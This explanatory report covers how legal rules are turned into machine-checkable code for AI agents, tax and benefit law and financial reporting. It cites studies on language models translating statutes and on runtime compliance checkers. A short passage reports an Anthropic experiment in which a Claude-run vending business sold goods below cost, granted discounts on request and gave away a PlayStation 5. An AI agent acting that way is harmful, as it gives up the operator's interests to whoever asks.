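# Machine-checkable regulation for AI agents built by third parties

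## What it means for a regulation to be machine-checkable

A regulation is machine-checkable when it states a requirement precisely enough that a program can determine, from recorded facts, whether someone met it. For example, a program can enforce a speed limit by comparing it with the speed a camera measured. Several governments have tried to put more of their law into a form like this. The practice is usually called rules as code, which means publishing an official or shared version of legal rules that software can execute. Financial regulators have partly done this for reporting rules and automatic trading limits, and researchers have written traffic rules in formal logic so that a program can check whether a self-driving car broke them. AI agents are a newer and harder case, mostly because other organisations design and run them and the regulator sees them from outside.

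### AI agents and who stands around them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as payments, messages or databases, with little step-by-step human direction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives five working features. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes something outside the conversation, and adjusts its plan in response to results. For example, a shop's customer-service agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, writes a reply, issues a refund, and passes the case to a human if it gets stuck.

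They treat calls to outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. This partly helps regulators, because software can log a tool call's name and arguments, whereas advice in free text is much harder to check.

Several organisations are usually responsible for one agent. A model developer trains the general-purpose language model, the provider builds the agent on top of it by adding instructions and a set of tools, and the deployer (here, the shop) puts the agent to use. One company may do all three jobs, or three companies may do one each. Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately, with different duties for the supplier of each. The affected person is the customer whose address and money the agent handles, and who has probably never heard of the provider. The regulator is the public body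 that enforces the rule, which for a rule about customers' personal data in Europe is a data-protection authority.

### Readable, executable, checkable

People use three similar terms for what software can do with a law, and a California statute from September 2026 illustrates all three. The statute (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026) governs customer service chatbots at private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue.

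If the state published that threshold as structured data, with fields for the measure, amount and currency, the rule would be machine-readable. Software could parse it and, for example, compare it with thresholds in other states. If somebody wrote a function that takes a company's revenue and returns "covered" or "not covered", that part of the law would be machine-executable. A rule is machine-checkable if a program can decide whether conduct complied with it. The statute is meant to get a customer who asks for a human connected to one within 15 minutes, and a program that has the times of the request and the connection can decide whether that happened.

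Law can easily be executable without being checkable. A function can take whether the customer consented as a yes-or-no input and return the legally correct answer for that input every time, even though the input is only what someone typed in.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance (drive below 50 km/h), and a standard, which a court or official applies afterwards (drive carefully). Programs are good at checking rules. The California statute contains both. Its 15-minute limit looks like a rule, but its duty to disclose that the chatbot is not human is a standard, because it applies only if the chatbot would be likely to mislead "a reasonable person". Logs don't record what a reasonable person would believe. A second AI model could read the transcript and guess, but its guess would be a forecast of a legal judgment, and the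 business and the prosecutor could each bring their own forecast.

The 15-minute limit is also flexible. The business only has to make "a good faith effort" to meet it, and "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance count as good faith. It can instead offer an appointment within one business day. There is no violation if unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's reasonable control prevented it from complying. So a program could establish that a customer waited 22 minutes and got no offer of an appointment without settling whether the business broke the law.

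Even the start of the clock can be uncertain. The customer must be able to ask for a human through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". Someone who types "is anybody real there?" may or may not have made a request. Legal theorists call this open texture, the unavoidable uncertainty about whether a general word covers a case nobody foresaw.

Many numerical limits in statutes probably have similar qualifications that soften them. A regulator who wants a machine to apply such a limit must either have the program flag cases for a person to judge, or have the drafters remove the qualifications and accept a harsher rule than the legislature wrote.

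### An example: no marketing email without recorded consent

Under one simple rule, a shop's customer-service agent may send a customer marketing email only if the shop has a record of that customer's consent. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) uses this example to test a program that checks agents against parts of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The agent can look up customers, take orders, issue refunds, and send service notices and marketing email. In one scenario, a customer writes that they consented to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign them up. The agent sends the email if nothing checks it, but the program blocks the email because the shop's consent system has no record of consent, and a customer's claim in a chat is not such a record.

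Checking the rule (a later section gives its formal version) takes more information than its one sentence suggests:

- Whether the message is marketing. In this shop, marketing emails and service notices go through different tools, so the name of the tool mostly settles it. A shop with a single "send email" tool would need something to classify the text, and an order confirmation with a discount code at the bottom would be a hard case.
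- Whose address it is, since one customer's consent does nothing for another.
- What the customer agreed to. Consent to delivery updates is not consent to marketing.
- When they agreed. The consent has to come before the email, and the customer must not have withdrawn it in between.
- Where the record came from. Kahani and colleagues accept consent only from the shop's own mechanism for capturing it, such as an opt-in box or a consent ledger, and never from what the customer says in conversation.

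None of this requires looking inside the model. Most of it concerns consent records in the shop's databases rather than the agent's behaviour. A check on the agent is therefore only as reliable as those records, and an outside authority needs some reason to trust them.

Someone also has to make a legal judgment before the program runs. The shop's policy file requires consent for marketing but not for customer support, because it classifies support as a "legitimate interest", another lawful ground under the GDPR for using personal data. The program applies that classification but cannot check whether a court would agree with it.

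### The five parts of a scheme

The email rule needs five things in order to work, and so does any other scheme of this kind.

- A specification, which is the precise statement of required or forbidden behaviour. For the shop it consists of a list of tools, a purpose for each tool, the data each purpose needs, and the condition that marketing requires earlier consent.
- A way to observe behaviour. The checking program sits between the agent and its tools and writes every message and every attempted action into a trace, a time-ordered record of what the system did and observed.
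- A check, meaning a program that compares the trace with the specification. It can run before an action takes effect, or later on a stored trace.
- A response when the check fails. The program can block the action, or remove data that the purpose doesn't need and test again. Either way it keeps a log for a reviewer. A regulator's responses are slower and heavier, such as a fine or an order to stop.
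- Someone who answers for the result, since software can't pay a fine.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) interprets recent US developments as placing accountability on the people and companies behind an agent. It notes that a California statute stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The chatbot statute similarly makes a large business liable for up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, whether or not it built the chatbot.

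For the email rule, most of the difficulty lies outside the check itself. Kahani and colleagues write that their main contribution is the step before it, which turns a free-form conversation into a trace of labelled events, and that their verification engine is not new. They also leave out any requirement that can't be checked from a single conversation. For example, the GDPR obliges organisations to assess privacy risks in advance, report data breaches and keep records of processing, and a program watching an agent talk to customers can't check any of these.

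### Why the regulator's position is hard

A shop that checks its own agent has large advantages over a regulator. It chose the agent's tools, so it can make the check easier by giving marketing email a separate tool. It also owns the consent records and decides what goes into the log. The regulator designed none of this and has to deal with many shops, each with its own tool names and logging practices. It usually cannot inspect the underlying model either. Inspection might not help much anyway, because nobody can yet predict from a model's internals what an agent will do with the next customer.

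An agent's behaviour also varies from one conversation to the next, because the model picks the tools, fills in the arguments and writes the text while it runs. Kahani and colleagues point out that the same deployment can comply in one dialogue and break the law in another with no change in code, prompt or model weights. Testing before release is therefore a weaker guide to how an agent will behave in use than it is for a product like a kettle.

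*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked for them, and offered to deliver products in person. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then installed at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These are anecdotes about 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. But a regulator who had seen the system only in Anthropic's offices would have got the wrong impression of how it would perform elsewhere.

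Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain three tacit assumptions of the AI Act: that a system has clear boundaries once it is in use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each actor's role is distinct. Their argument supports monitoring agents' behavior instead of certifying the agents themselves. Writing about providers, Nannini and colleagues similarly say that an agent's legal duties depend on the domain it works in, the outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. They advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is also roughly what someone would need to write a specification.

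### Whether any law yet addresses agents as such

The AI Act has no legal definition of "agent". Nannini and colleagues think this was deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems by function and its drafters did not want to rewrite definitions whenever designs changed. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and that the existing rules for AI systems and models cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

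The missing definition has a limited effect on the shop. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary customer-service agent generally isn't one, so it is mainly subject to the Act's transparency rules. The ban on marketing email without consent comes from privacy law and applies whether a person or a program sends the message.

California tried to define AI agents in law but did not finish. An early version of its bill SB 1106 covered only "stochastic" (partly random) AI that could pursue multistep goals, act through tools and reach outside its own network or command environment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, calls this definition "neither simple nor broad". It cites an objection from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, that a system able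 to act through outside services would escape the law merely because it couldn't leave its network by itself. The committee's analysts preferred to define agents by what they do. Legislators rewrote the text in July, but according to GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) the bill stalled in committee on 13 August. It would have added agents to a state risk analysis and an inventory, but it would not have set rules for operators on how their agents must behave.

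The closest binding conduct rules cover chatbots. From 1 January 2027, a new New York law will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features when companion chatbots talk to under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). China has had binding measures on human-like companion services since July 2026, but they exclude customer service, among other things, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. California's chatbot statute, which should take effect on 1 January 2027, covers the AI customer-service agents of large businesses, because its definition includes any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses for that purpose. However, the statute never uses "agent" for the software, and "customer service agent" in its text means a human.

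Documents that do address agents by name tend to be guidance or policy. In May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on adopting agentic AI, which the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) describes as neither statute nor binding regulation. The same month three Chinese authorities issued Implementation Opinions on agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The Opinions call for boundaries between decisions only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take by itself. They also say agents must not exceed what the user authorised. As with the email rule, a program could check this if it had a reliable record of authorisations. The Opinions also foresee filing requirements, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors.

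The consultancy Trivium China (2026) reads the Opinions as high-level groundwork for later regulation. In November, 20 Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, followed with a pact on agents that ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes as self-regulatory. As of early December 2026, there is no clear example of a binding behavioural code written for AI agents in general. China is the most likely exception, because its regulators can turn the Opinions into rules sector by sector, and some may have begun.

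## How legal text is turned into executable rules

Turning a law into a program means finding every condition, exception, definition and cross-reference in the text, deciding where the program will get each fact it needs, writing the logic, and testing it on cases with known answers. People have done this by hand since at least the early 1980s. Language models can now do much of it, though their error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error.

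### The British Nationality Act as a program

In 1983, researchers at Imperial College London translated about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages into logical rules for Prolog, a programming language that works backwards from a question to the facts that would answer it. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how they did it.

The Act's first clause makes someone a British citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act took effect and, at the time of the birth, a parent was a citizen or had settled in the country. In pseudocode (a program written for people to read) this becomes:

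```
citizen_by_birth(child) if
    born_in_UK(child)
    and birth_date(child) is 1 January 1983 or later
    and some parent of child, on birth_date(child),
        was a citizen or was settled in the UK
```

The conditions are easy to find here, but the definitions took more work because they are in other parts of the Act. Under section 50 a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 a child can become legitimate later if the parents marry. So "parent" had to become "parent on a given date" in every rule that used the word.

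Each fact also needs a source. The program can calculate whether a date falls after the Act took effect and use other rules to establish whether a parent counts as settled, but it has to ask the user where the child was born. Whether someone had the right of abode depends on another statute, the Immigration Act 1971, so the program needs either a human expert or an encoding of that statute too.

To test the rules, the researchers queried the program about real and hypothetical people, including Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983. The program prompted the user for his father's identity and the father's status at the end of 1982, then concluded that Peter was a citizen. When the user asked how it had reached that conclusion, it listed the rules it had used.

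Much of the encoding was trial and error. For example, a later subsection gives a separate right to people who are not citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to report the date and the section as well as "yes". Sergot and colleagues think some trial and error is unavoidable, because a programmer can prove that a program meets its specification but has no equally rigorous way to prove that the specification matches the law.

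The hardest passage of the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false, a convention called negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions, because the general rule stands if nobody can show that an exception applies. (The marketing rule in the previous section uses it too, since no record of consent counts as no consent.) But if the encoder used it throughout the abandoned-baby rule, the program would fail to prove that the unknown parents qualified, treat that as false, and deny the baby the citizenship that the Act is meant to grant. The researchers also noticed that the Act had no provision for parents who turn up later and prove not to qualify.

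Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without legal help. The whole Act came to about 500 rules. The team got about 150 of them running on a small computer and did only light testing. The project is good evidence that a statute can be encoded, but much weaker evidence that the encoding was correct.

### From a research project to government policy

Layman Allen argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help people draft laws. Governments became seriously interested much later, mostly through work in France and New Zealand. France developed OpenFisca, an open-source platform for coded rules. It also developed a tool for modelling policy changes before they take effect, and services such as Mes Aides that run on coded rules.

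New Zealand began its Better Rules programme in 2018 by putting legislative drafters, policy specialists, service designers and software developers in one team for three weeks. The team tried to code the Holidays Act and the Rates Rebate Act, which lowers property taxes for people on low incomes. They found that coding a law is difficult when nobody wrote the policy or the law with code in mind, and concluded that a mixed team like theirs was an effective way to do it. Their method first produces a concept model, decision trees and rule statements, then uses them to write both the English text and the code.

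The OECD's primer *Cracking the Code* (2020) turned these trials into a general proposal. At present, each business and agency reads the law, writes its own code and can make its own mistakes. The OECD proposes that governments publish an official machine-consumable version of some rules alongside the ordinary text, ideally drafting both together. (A later section covers the legal status of such a version.) Businesses and agencies would probably then apply the rules more consistently, but a mistake in the official version would reach everyone who used it. The OECD described most of the projects as experiments that nobody had yet scaled up.

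### Exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions

Statutes tend to give the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language of the same name designed around this pattern. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. The seller must have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the exempt profit at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A third denies the exemption to anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years.

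Catala handles this with default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. It represents a value as

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- d⟩

where d is the general result, c is the condition for it, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one gives a result, that is the answer. If none does, the answer is d when c is true, and there is no answer when c is false. If two or more give results, the program stops with an error and doesn't choose between them. For the home sale, d is $250,000 and the exception gives $500,000 when a couple meets the extra conditions. An exception can itself be an expression of this form, with exceptions of its own.

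The error message is useful because exceptions collide when either the encoder forgot to rank them or the law contradicts itself. Merigoux and colleagues also proved by computer that the central step of Catala's compiler (the software that turns Catala code into ordinary code) preserves the program's meaning. The proof rules out one source of mistakes, but it can't show that the encoder read the statute correctly, so they rely on people for that. French agencies typically have lawyers write a plain-language specification and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. In one agency, the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers clarifying the specification. Merigoux and colleagues propose that a lawyer and a programmer work side by side instead, with each paragraph of law directly above its code.

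Suppose a city introduces a heating allowance:

1. A resident aged 67 or over receives €50 a month.
2. A resident with savings above €20,000 does not receive the allowance.
3. Paragraph 2 does not apply to a resident who has cared for a disabled relative for two years.

In pseudocode:

```
allowance(person, month):
    normally:  €50 if age(person, month) >= 67, otherwise €0     # par. 1
    except:    €0  if too_much_savings(person, month)            # par. 2

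too_much_savings(person, month):
    normally:  true if savings(person, month) > €20,000          # par. 2
    except:    false if long_term_carer(person, month)           # par. 3

long_term_carer(person, month):
    ???
```

Paragraph 3 only switches off paragraph 2. An encoder who wrote it as "pay carers €50" would end up paying 40-year-olds.

The last function is hard to write because the text doesn't say when the two years of care must fall. Ana is 70, has savings of €25,000, and looked after her disabled brother from 2012 to 2015. She gets €50 a month if "has cared for two years" means at any time in her life, but nothing if it means the two years up to now. The text also doesn't say whether two separate one-year spells add up. A clerk might not notice these gaps until Ana applied, but a programmer has to resolve them to finish the function. Section 121 is much more precise, since it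 requires periods that add up to two years within the five years before the sale. Even so, Merigoux and colleagues needed a separate regulation to establish that a year there means 365 days.

A legal provision can support two readings that give different results when encoded. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) encodes the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. When Korea changed the size limits in 2015, firms that had qualified under the old limits kept their status until 31 March 2018. Korean law at the time also gave firms that outgrew the limits a three-year grace period, but one sentence in the transitional provision excluded the protected firms from it. The exclusion might be permanent, or it might end with the protection, in which case these firms could start a grace period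 in April 2018. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question, and the two readings give different answers in 189 cases in the dataset. In 130 of those, the firm's annual report described its status as the permanent reading implies. This is evidence of how firms understood the sentence, although a court could still disagree.

### Entitlements and conduct

The rules for the heating allowance, the home-sale exemption and British citizenship all determine an amount or a status from a set of facts. Rules for an AI agent mostly concern conduct, and lawyers and logicians sort such rules into prohibitions, obligations and permissions. The study of reasoning with these categories is called deontic logic.

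Rules about conduct, unlike benefits calculations, can be violated. A speed limit still applies to a driver who is breaking it, so a program that checks the limit needs both a statement of what should happen and a record of what did. Prohibitions are probably the easiest conduct rules to check because a program can test each action before it takes effect. For example, it can check the consent records before an agent sends a marketing email. Obligations are harder because a business can break one by doing nothing, which leaves the program no action to intercept. If a business must connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes, the program has to keep track of the time. Permissions can't be broken and mostly serve as exceptions to prohibitions, as when consent permits an email that the law would otherwise forbid.

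*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) encodes conduct rules from the junctions section of the UK's Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted English that software can translate into Prolog, and runs them in a simple traffic simulation. Monitoring programs log possible violations in the simulation, and a separate component decides whether each one is punishable or falls under an exception. In the Highway Code, a capitalised MUST marks a legal duty, such as stopping at a stop sign. Most of the other rules describe a good driver with phrases that people understand but software can't evaluate, such as "should" and "take extra care". The paper also assumes that the vehicle's sensors are always right, which a regulator could not assume about an agent's logs.

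Most existing projects compute entitlements, largely because of the laws they chose to encode. Merigoux and colleagues restrict themselves to areas expected to require little human judgement, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions. Sergot and colleagues chose an Act that is mostly definitions, and the parts they left out included its offences and many of the Secretary of State's discretionary decisions. Entitlements are probably also more practical to compute, because governments have to calculate benefits anyway and applicants supply the facts on a form, whereas checking compliance with a conduct rule requires someone to monitor behaviour.

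The languages are a smaller obstacle. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) mentions an older language, LLD, that has operators for time and obligation, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes adding both kinds of operator to Catala. An obligation operator lets the person encoding a law write down a duty, but somebody still has to collect evidence of whether it was met.

### Vehicles in the park

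In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart thought that any general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases that somebody has to decide. This is the open texture described in the previous section, and an encoder faces it when writing a function such as `is_vehicle`.

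One option is to define "vehicle", for instance as anything on wheels with a motor above 250 watts. The program then gives the same answer every time, but the person who encoded the rule has made new law. This definition keeps out a powerful electric wheelchair and lets in a horse-drawn cart.

The encoder can also make the program ask a human. The Act lets the Secretary of State extend a time limit in special circumstances, so Sergot and colleagues wrote a second rule with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to do so. This works for citizenship cases, which can wait, but it works for an agent that sends thousands of messages an hour only if very few of them need a human decision.

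The last option is to flag the word as unresolved. The nationality program could return an answer such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The legal language s(LAW), also covered in *Programming Languages and Law*, gives several answers, depending on how one resolves the ambiguity. A flagged answer shows what is unresolved, but a program that has to allow or block an action can't act on it. For agents, the sensible compromise is probably to automate the cases that are clearly allowed or clearly forbidden and send the rest to a person.

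German hospital rules illustrate what can be lost when an encoder replaces a judgement with a number. Hospitals need a minimum volume of certain procedures to be entitled to perform them, but the insurers who decide must also consider whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that the share of hospital sites below the threshold that insurers still treated as entitled rose from 34% to 64% over the four years studied, a change that no fixed threshold could have reproduced. Bae also cites an Australian study in which legally trained people encoded parts of the Copyright Act differently unless they first agreed on the key terms.

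### Language models as translators

In 2020 the OECD wrote that no tool could turn legal text into code fully automatically and accurately. Language models have come much closer since then, but the published success rates measure quite different things.

The easiest test to pass is whether the code is well formed. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), one of the few projects about duties, used GPT-4o to turn the data-breach notification laws of 13 US states into Python, and nearly all of the code compiled. Code that compiles can still encode the wrong rule, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy.

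Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, checked meaning as well. They took 20 rules from German court decisions, all about the solid white line on roads, and had GPT-4.1 translate them into Prolog. Their prompt makes the model work in four stages:

- It identifies who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it.
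- It describes the road scene, including facts that the rule leaves out, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
- It writes the logic and briefly explains it.
- It puts everything into a standard format that a person can review.

Human assessors judged 15 of the 20 four-stage translations correct. When the model was given 19 worked examples instead of the four stages, it got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a restricted form of English. The advantage of the four stages is less certain than it looks, because their results differed from those of the ordinary-English prompt on only five rules, with the four stages right on four of them.

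The mistakes are more informative than the totals. In one rule, the driver must not start overtaking because the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. No method captured the link between the narrow lane and the prohibition. For a phrase like "safe distance", the model tended to write a condition called `safe_distance` with no number in it, which looks finished but leaves the open texture unresolved. Rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become flat prohibitions, because plain Prolog has no built-in way to represent time (a later section covers logics that do). GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

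Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested much newer models on US tax forms and their instructions. The models wrote a small function for each box on a form, and the researchers ran these functions on tax returns that accountants had prepared independently. The table shows the share of returns with every box right, first after a single pass and then after two kinds of repair that used a separate set of worked returns.

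| Model | Single pass | General debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5.5 got 89% of individual boxes right in a single pass but only about half of the returns, because small errors add up. Han and colleagues propose box-by-box repair, but it beat general debugging for only one model. Their headline comparison, 100% against 66% for the best model alone, also needs care, because the 66% comes from GPT-6 filling in the returns directly with web search. When GPT-6 wrote a program instead, it got 95% before any repair. Tax forms are also a favourable case, because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute and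 written out the steps for ordinary taxpayers, and worked returns are available to test against.

Conduct rules rarely come with worked answers. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on obligations, permissions and prohibitions, each with a reference program in Prolog. Training improved the programs that models wrote, but as of April 2026 it had not made them reliable.

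Even without a correct encoding to check against, researchers can compare models' encodings with each other. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a logic solver to search each pair of encodings for cases that they decide differently. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Some disagreements were mistakes. But in the AI Act's ban on sorting people by race from biometric data, eight models split four to four on whether an exception covers any law-enforcement use or only data that the police acquired lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree with each other about this exception. The models were from early 2026 and saw only the text of each provision, so newer models with more context would probably make fewer mistakes, though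 it is less clear that they would agree on the exception.

Bae's Korean data also include firms' statements, from their annual reports, of whether they count as small or medium-sized. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given exactly the provisions it needed, wrote programs that matched Bae's own reading of the law in 98.9% of cases but the firms' statements in only 89.0%. Bae's hand-written rule matched the statements in 89.1%. Some of the firms' self-assessments are surely wrong, and Bae's rule leaves out tests of who owns a firm, an omission that seemed to explain about a third of a sample of the mismatches. Even so, a program can clearly score very well by using the same interpretation of the law as its grader.

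Testing on past cases has limits too. Some of the programs lacked the Korean transitional provision and gave the protected firms an ordinary grace period instead. These programs give the right answers up to 2017, but for the wrong legal reason, and under the permanent reading they give wrong answers from 2018. A test that used only the years up to 2017 would have missed the mistake.

A regulator encoding a new rule for AI agents would have no past applications of the rule to test the encoding against. The regulator could commission several independent encodings and search for cases where they disagree, as Vernie and Grabmair did. This would find some of the ambiguities early, but not mistakes that all the encoders share.

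## Financial reporting rules published as code

Financial reporting is probably the most mature use of regulation as code, largely because banks already have to turn the rules into software. A bank regularly sends regulators reports on its mortgages, capital and trades, and the regulators' instructions define what goes in each field. Normally every bank, or a vendor it pays, writes its own program from those instructions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) alone receives 500,000 scheduled reports a year, according to its *Digital regulatory reporting*. UK regulators and the derivatives industry have each tried to write the program once for everyone. The UK project never got past pilots, but several banks now use the industry's code.

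### The UK pilots

The FCA and the Bank of England tested reporting rules written as code at a hackathon in November 2017. Participants converted a small set of reporting instructions into code, which pulled the required figures from a simulation of a firm's systems. When someone changed a definition in the instructions, the data the code returned changed too.

A six-month pilot with six large banks and lenders followed in 2018. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* explains how the team coded two rules, one on bank capital and one on risky mortgages. Under the mortgage rule, no more than 15% of the mortgages a lender sells may exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. Regulatory experts and engineers wrote it in JavaScript, a common programming language. In pseudocode it is roughly:

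```
large(mortgage) = loan(mortgage) > 4.5 × declared_income(mortgage)
share           = number of large mortgages / number of mortgages sold
compliant       = share <= 15%
```

For example, someone who earns £40,000 and borrows £190,000 has a large mortgage, because 4.5 times their income is £180,000. If a lender sold 2,000 mortgages and 260 were large, its share is 13% and it passes. In the pilot, the regulator's computer sent the code to each lender's computer, which ran it on invented mortgage data in a standard format. Only the result went back, although the regulator could request data separately.

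This rule is about as clear as financial rules get. Even so, the team found that many instructions meant to be unambiguous were not detailed enough to code, so a person had to make further assumptions. It also sorted misunderstandings about data definitions into four kinds, which could all affect a term like "declared income":

- The definition covers something it was meant to leave out, such as a one-off inheritance.
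- It leaves out something it was meant to cover, such as a pension.
- It depends on another term that nobody has defined, such as "regular earnings".
- The definition is clear, but the lender can't tell whether its own data meet it, perhaps because an old database doesn't record whether income is before or after tax.

### Whether the UK scheme would pay for itself

The second phase ran from February to October 2019 and focused on the business case. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, published in January 2020, estimates that a large firm spent about £450,000 a year on running its mortgage reporting and another £700,000 on changes to it. These figures include staff costs but not technology costs, which firms found too hard to attribute to reporting.

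The team named inconsistent interpretation of the rules as one of the biggest cost drivers, along with preparing reports and dealing with queries. In its survey, interpretation accounted for about 15% of mortgage reporting costs, compared with 30% for preparing data and 40% for producing reports. Misreadings probably add to the other costs too, since a firm that is unsure what a field means will build the report more slowly and get more queries about it.

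To estimate savings, the team assumed that regulators would write the code and a new central body would run the shared system. The body would cost about £5.3 million to set up and £3 million a year to run. A large firm's interpretation costs would fall by 65% and its production costs by half, but its data preparation costs would rise by 3%. Its total costs would fall by 33% excluding its share of the central body's costs, but by only 2% including that share.

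The assessment models several ways of introducing the system. The table shows the results for one large firm.

| Scenario | Firm recovers its investment | Net result after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages only | Not within 10 years | −£457,000 |
| Mortgages only, reusing existing standards | Year 3 | +£3.6 million |
| Mortgages only, with a £3 million rule change soon after launch | Year 4 | +£661,000 |
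| Mortgages and two other kinds of report | Year 7 | +£8.7 million |

The last row is the least reliable because the two other kinds of report are hypothetical. In the model, they eventually save the firm about £1 million and £1.2 million a year, compared with £99,000 for mortgages. The model also excludes the regulators' costs. Still, the comparison suggests that a shared encoding is hard to justify for a single narrow set of rules, and much easier if it reuses existing standards or arrives when firms have to rebuild their systems anyway.

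The team found no existing product that met all its requirements. The product had to work for firms of every size, use open standards, avoid depending on a particular technology, be extendable to other reports, and be clear enough for a lawyer or compliance officer to check. Plain JavaScript failed because it tied everyone to one language, and several commercial products used proprietary standards.

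Its work on data was more encouraging. Ten UK mortgage reports contained a total of 860 data definitions. In six weeks, the team built a model that could describe all ten reports with 160 definitions, but nobody had validated the model or used it in a live report.

In Phase 3, the regulators mostly dropped the code and continued the work on data. PA Consulting, which reviewed the programme for them, recommended first building a dictionary of precisely defined terms and not yet committing to a tool for executable rules. According to the FCA, the two regulators worked separately on data collection in the first half of 2020. The FCA made the project part of its wider data strategy, as groundwork for "eventually" creating executable rules. The regulators resumed joint work in February 2021 with a plan that the Bank of England and FCA's *Transforming Data Collection* summarises as common data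 standards, better-written instructions and more integrated reporting. According to the Bank of England's *How are we improving data collection?*, the Bank's latest project began in spring 2025, and the first item on its programme was a consultation on deletions. Neither regulator appears to have put executable reporting rules of its own into live use.

### The derivatives industry's version

Derivatives are contracts, such as options and swaps, whose value depends on something else, like a share price or an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed to make this market more transparent, and many countries now require firms to report their trades to databases called trade repositories. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body with over 1,000 member institutions, publishes free code that produces these reports. The code is called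 Digital Regulatory Reporting, the same name as the UK project.

Derivatives were a better starting point than mortgages. The four firms in the UK survey that gave figures for derivatives spent an average of £7.1 million a year on reporting them, about six times as much as on mortgages. UK firms in the survey reported derivatives to an average of seven jurisdictions, so they could reuse a shared encoding. The industry also had widely used data standards already. In 2019 the UK team worked with ISDA to code four data points from two derivatives reports, using a data model that ISDA was developing.

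That model, the Common Domain Model (CDM), is an open-source standard for describing financial products, trades and the events in a trade's life. ISDA combines it with an interpretation of each set of rules agreed by an industry committee, and converts the two into code. (A later section discusses what happens when regulated firms write the interpretation.)

As a simplified example, suppose Bank A sells Bank B an option to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each while the shares trade at $60. The rules require both banks to report the trade's notional amount, a measure of its size.

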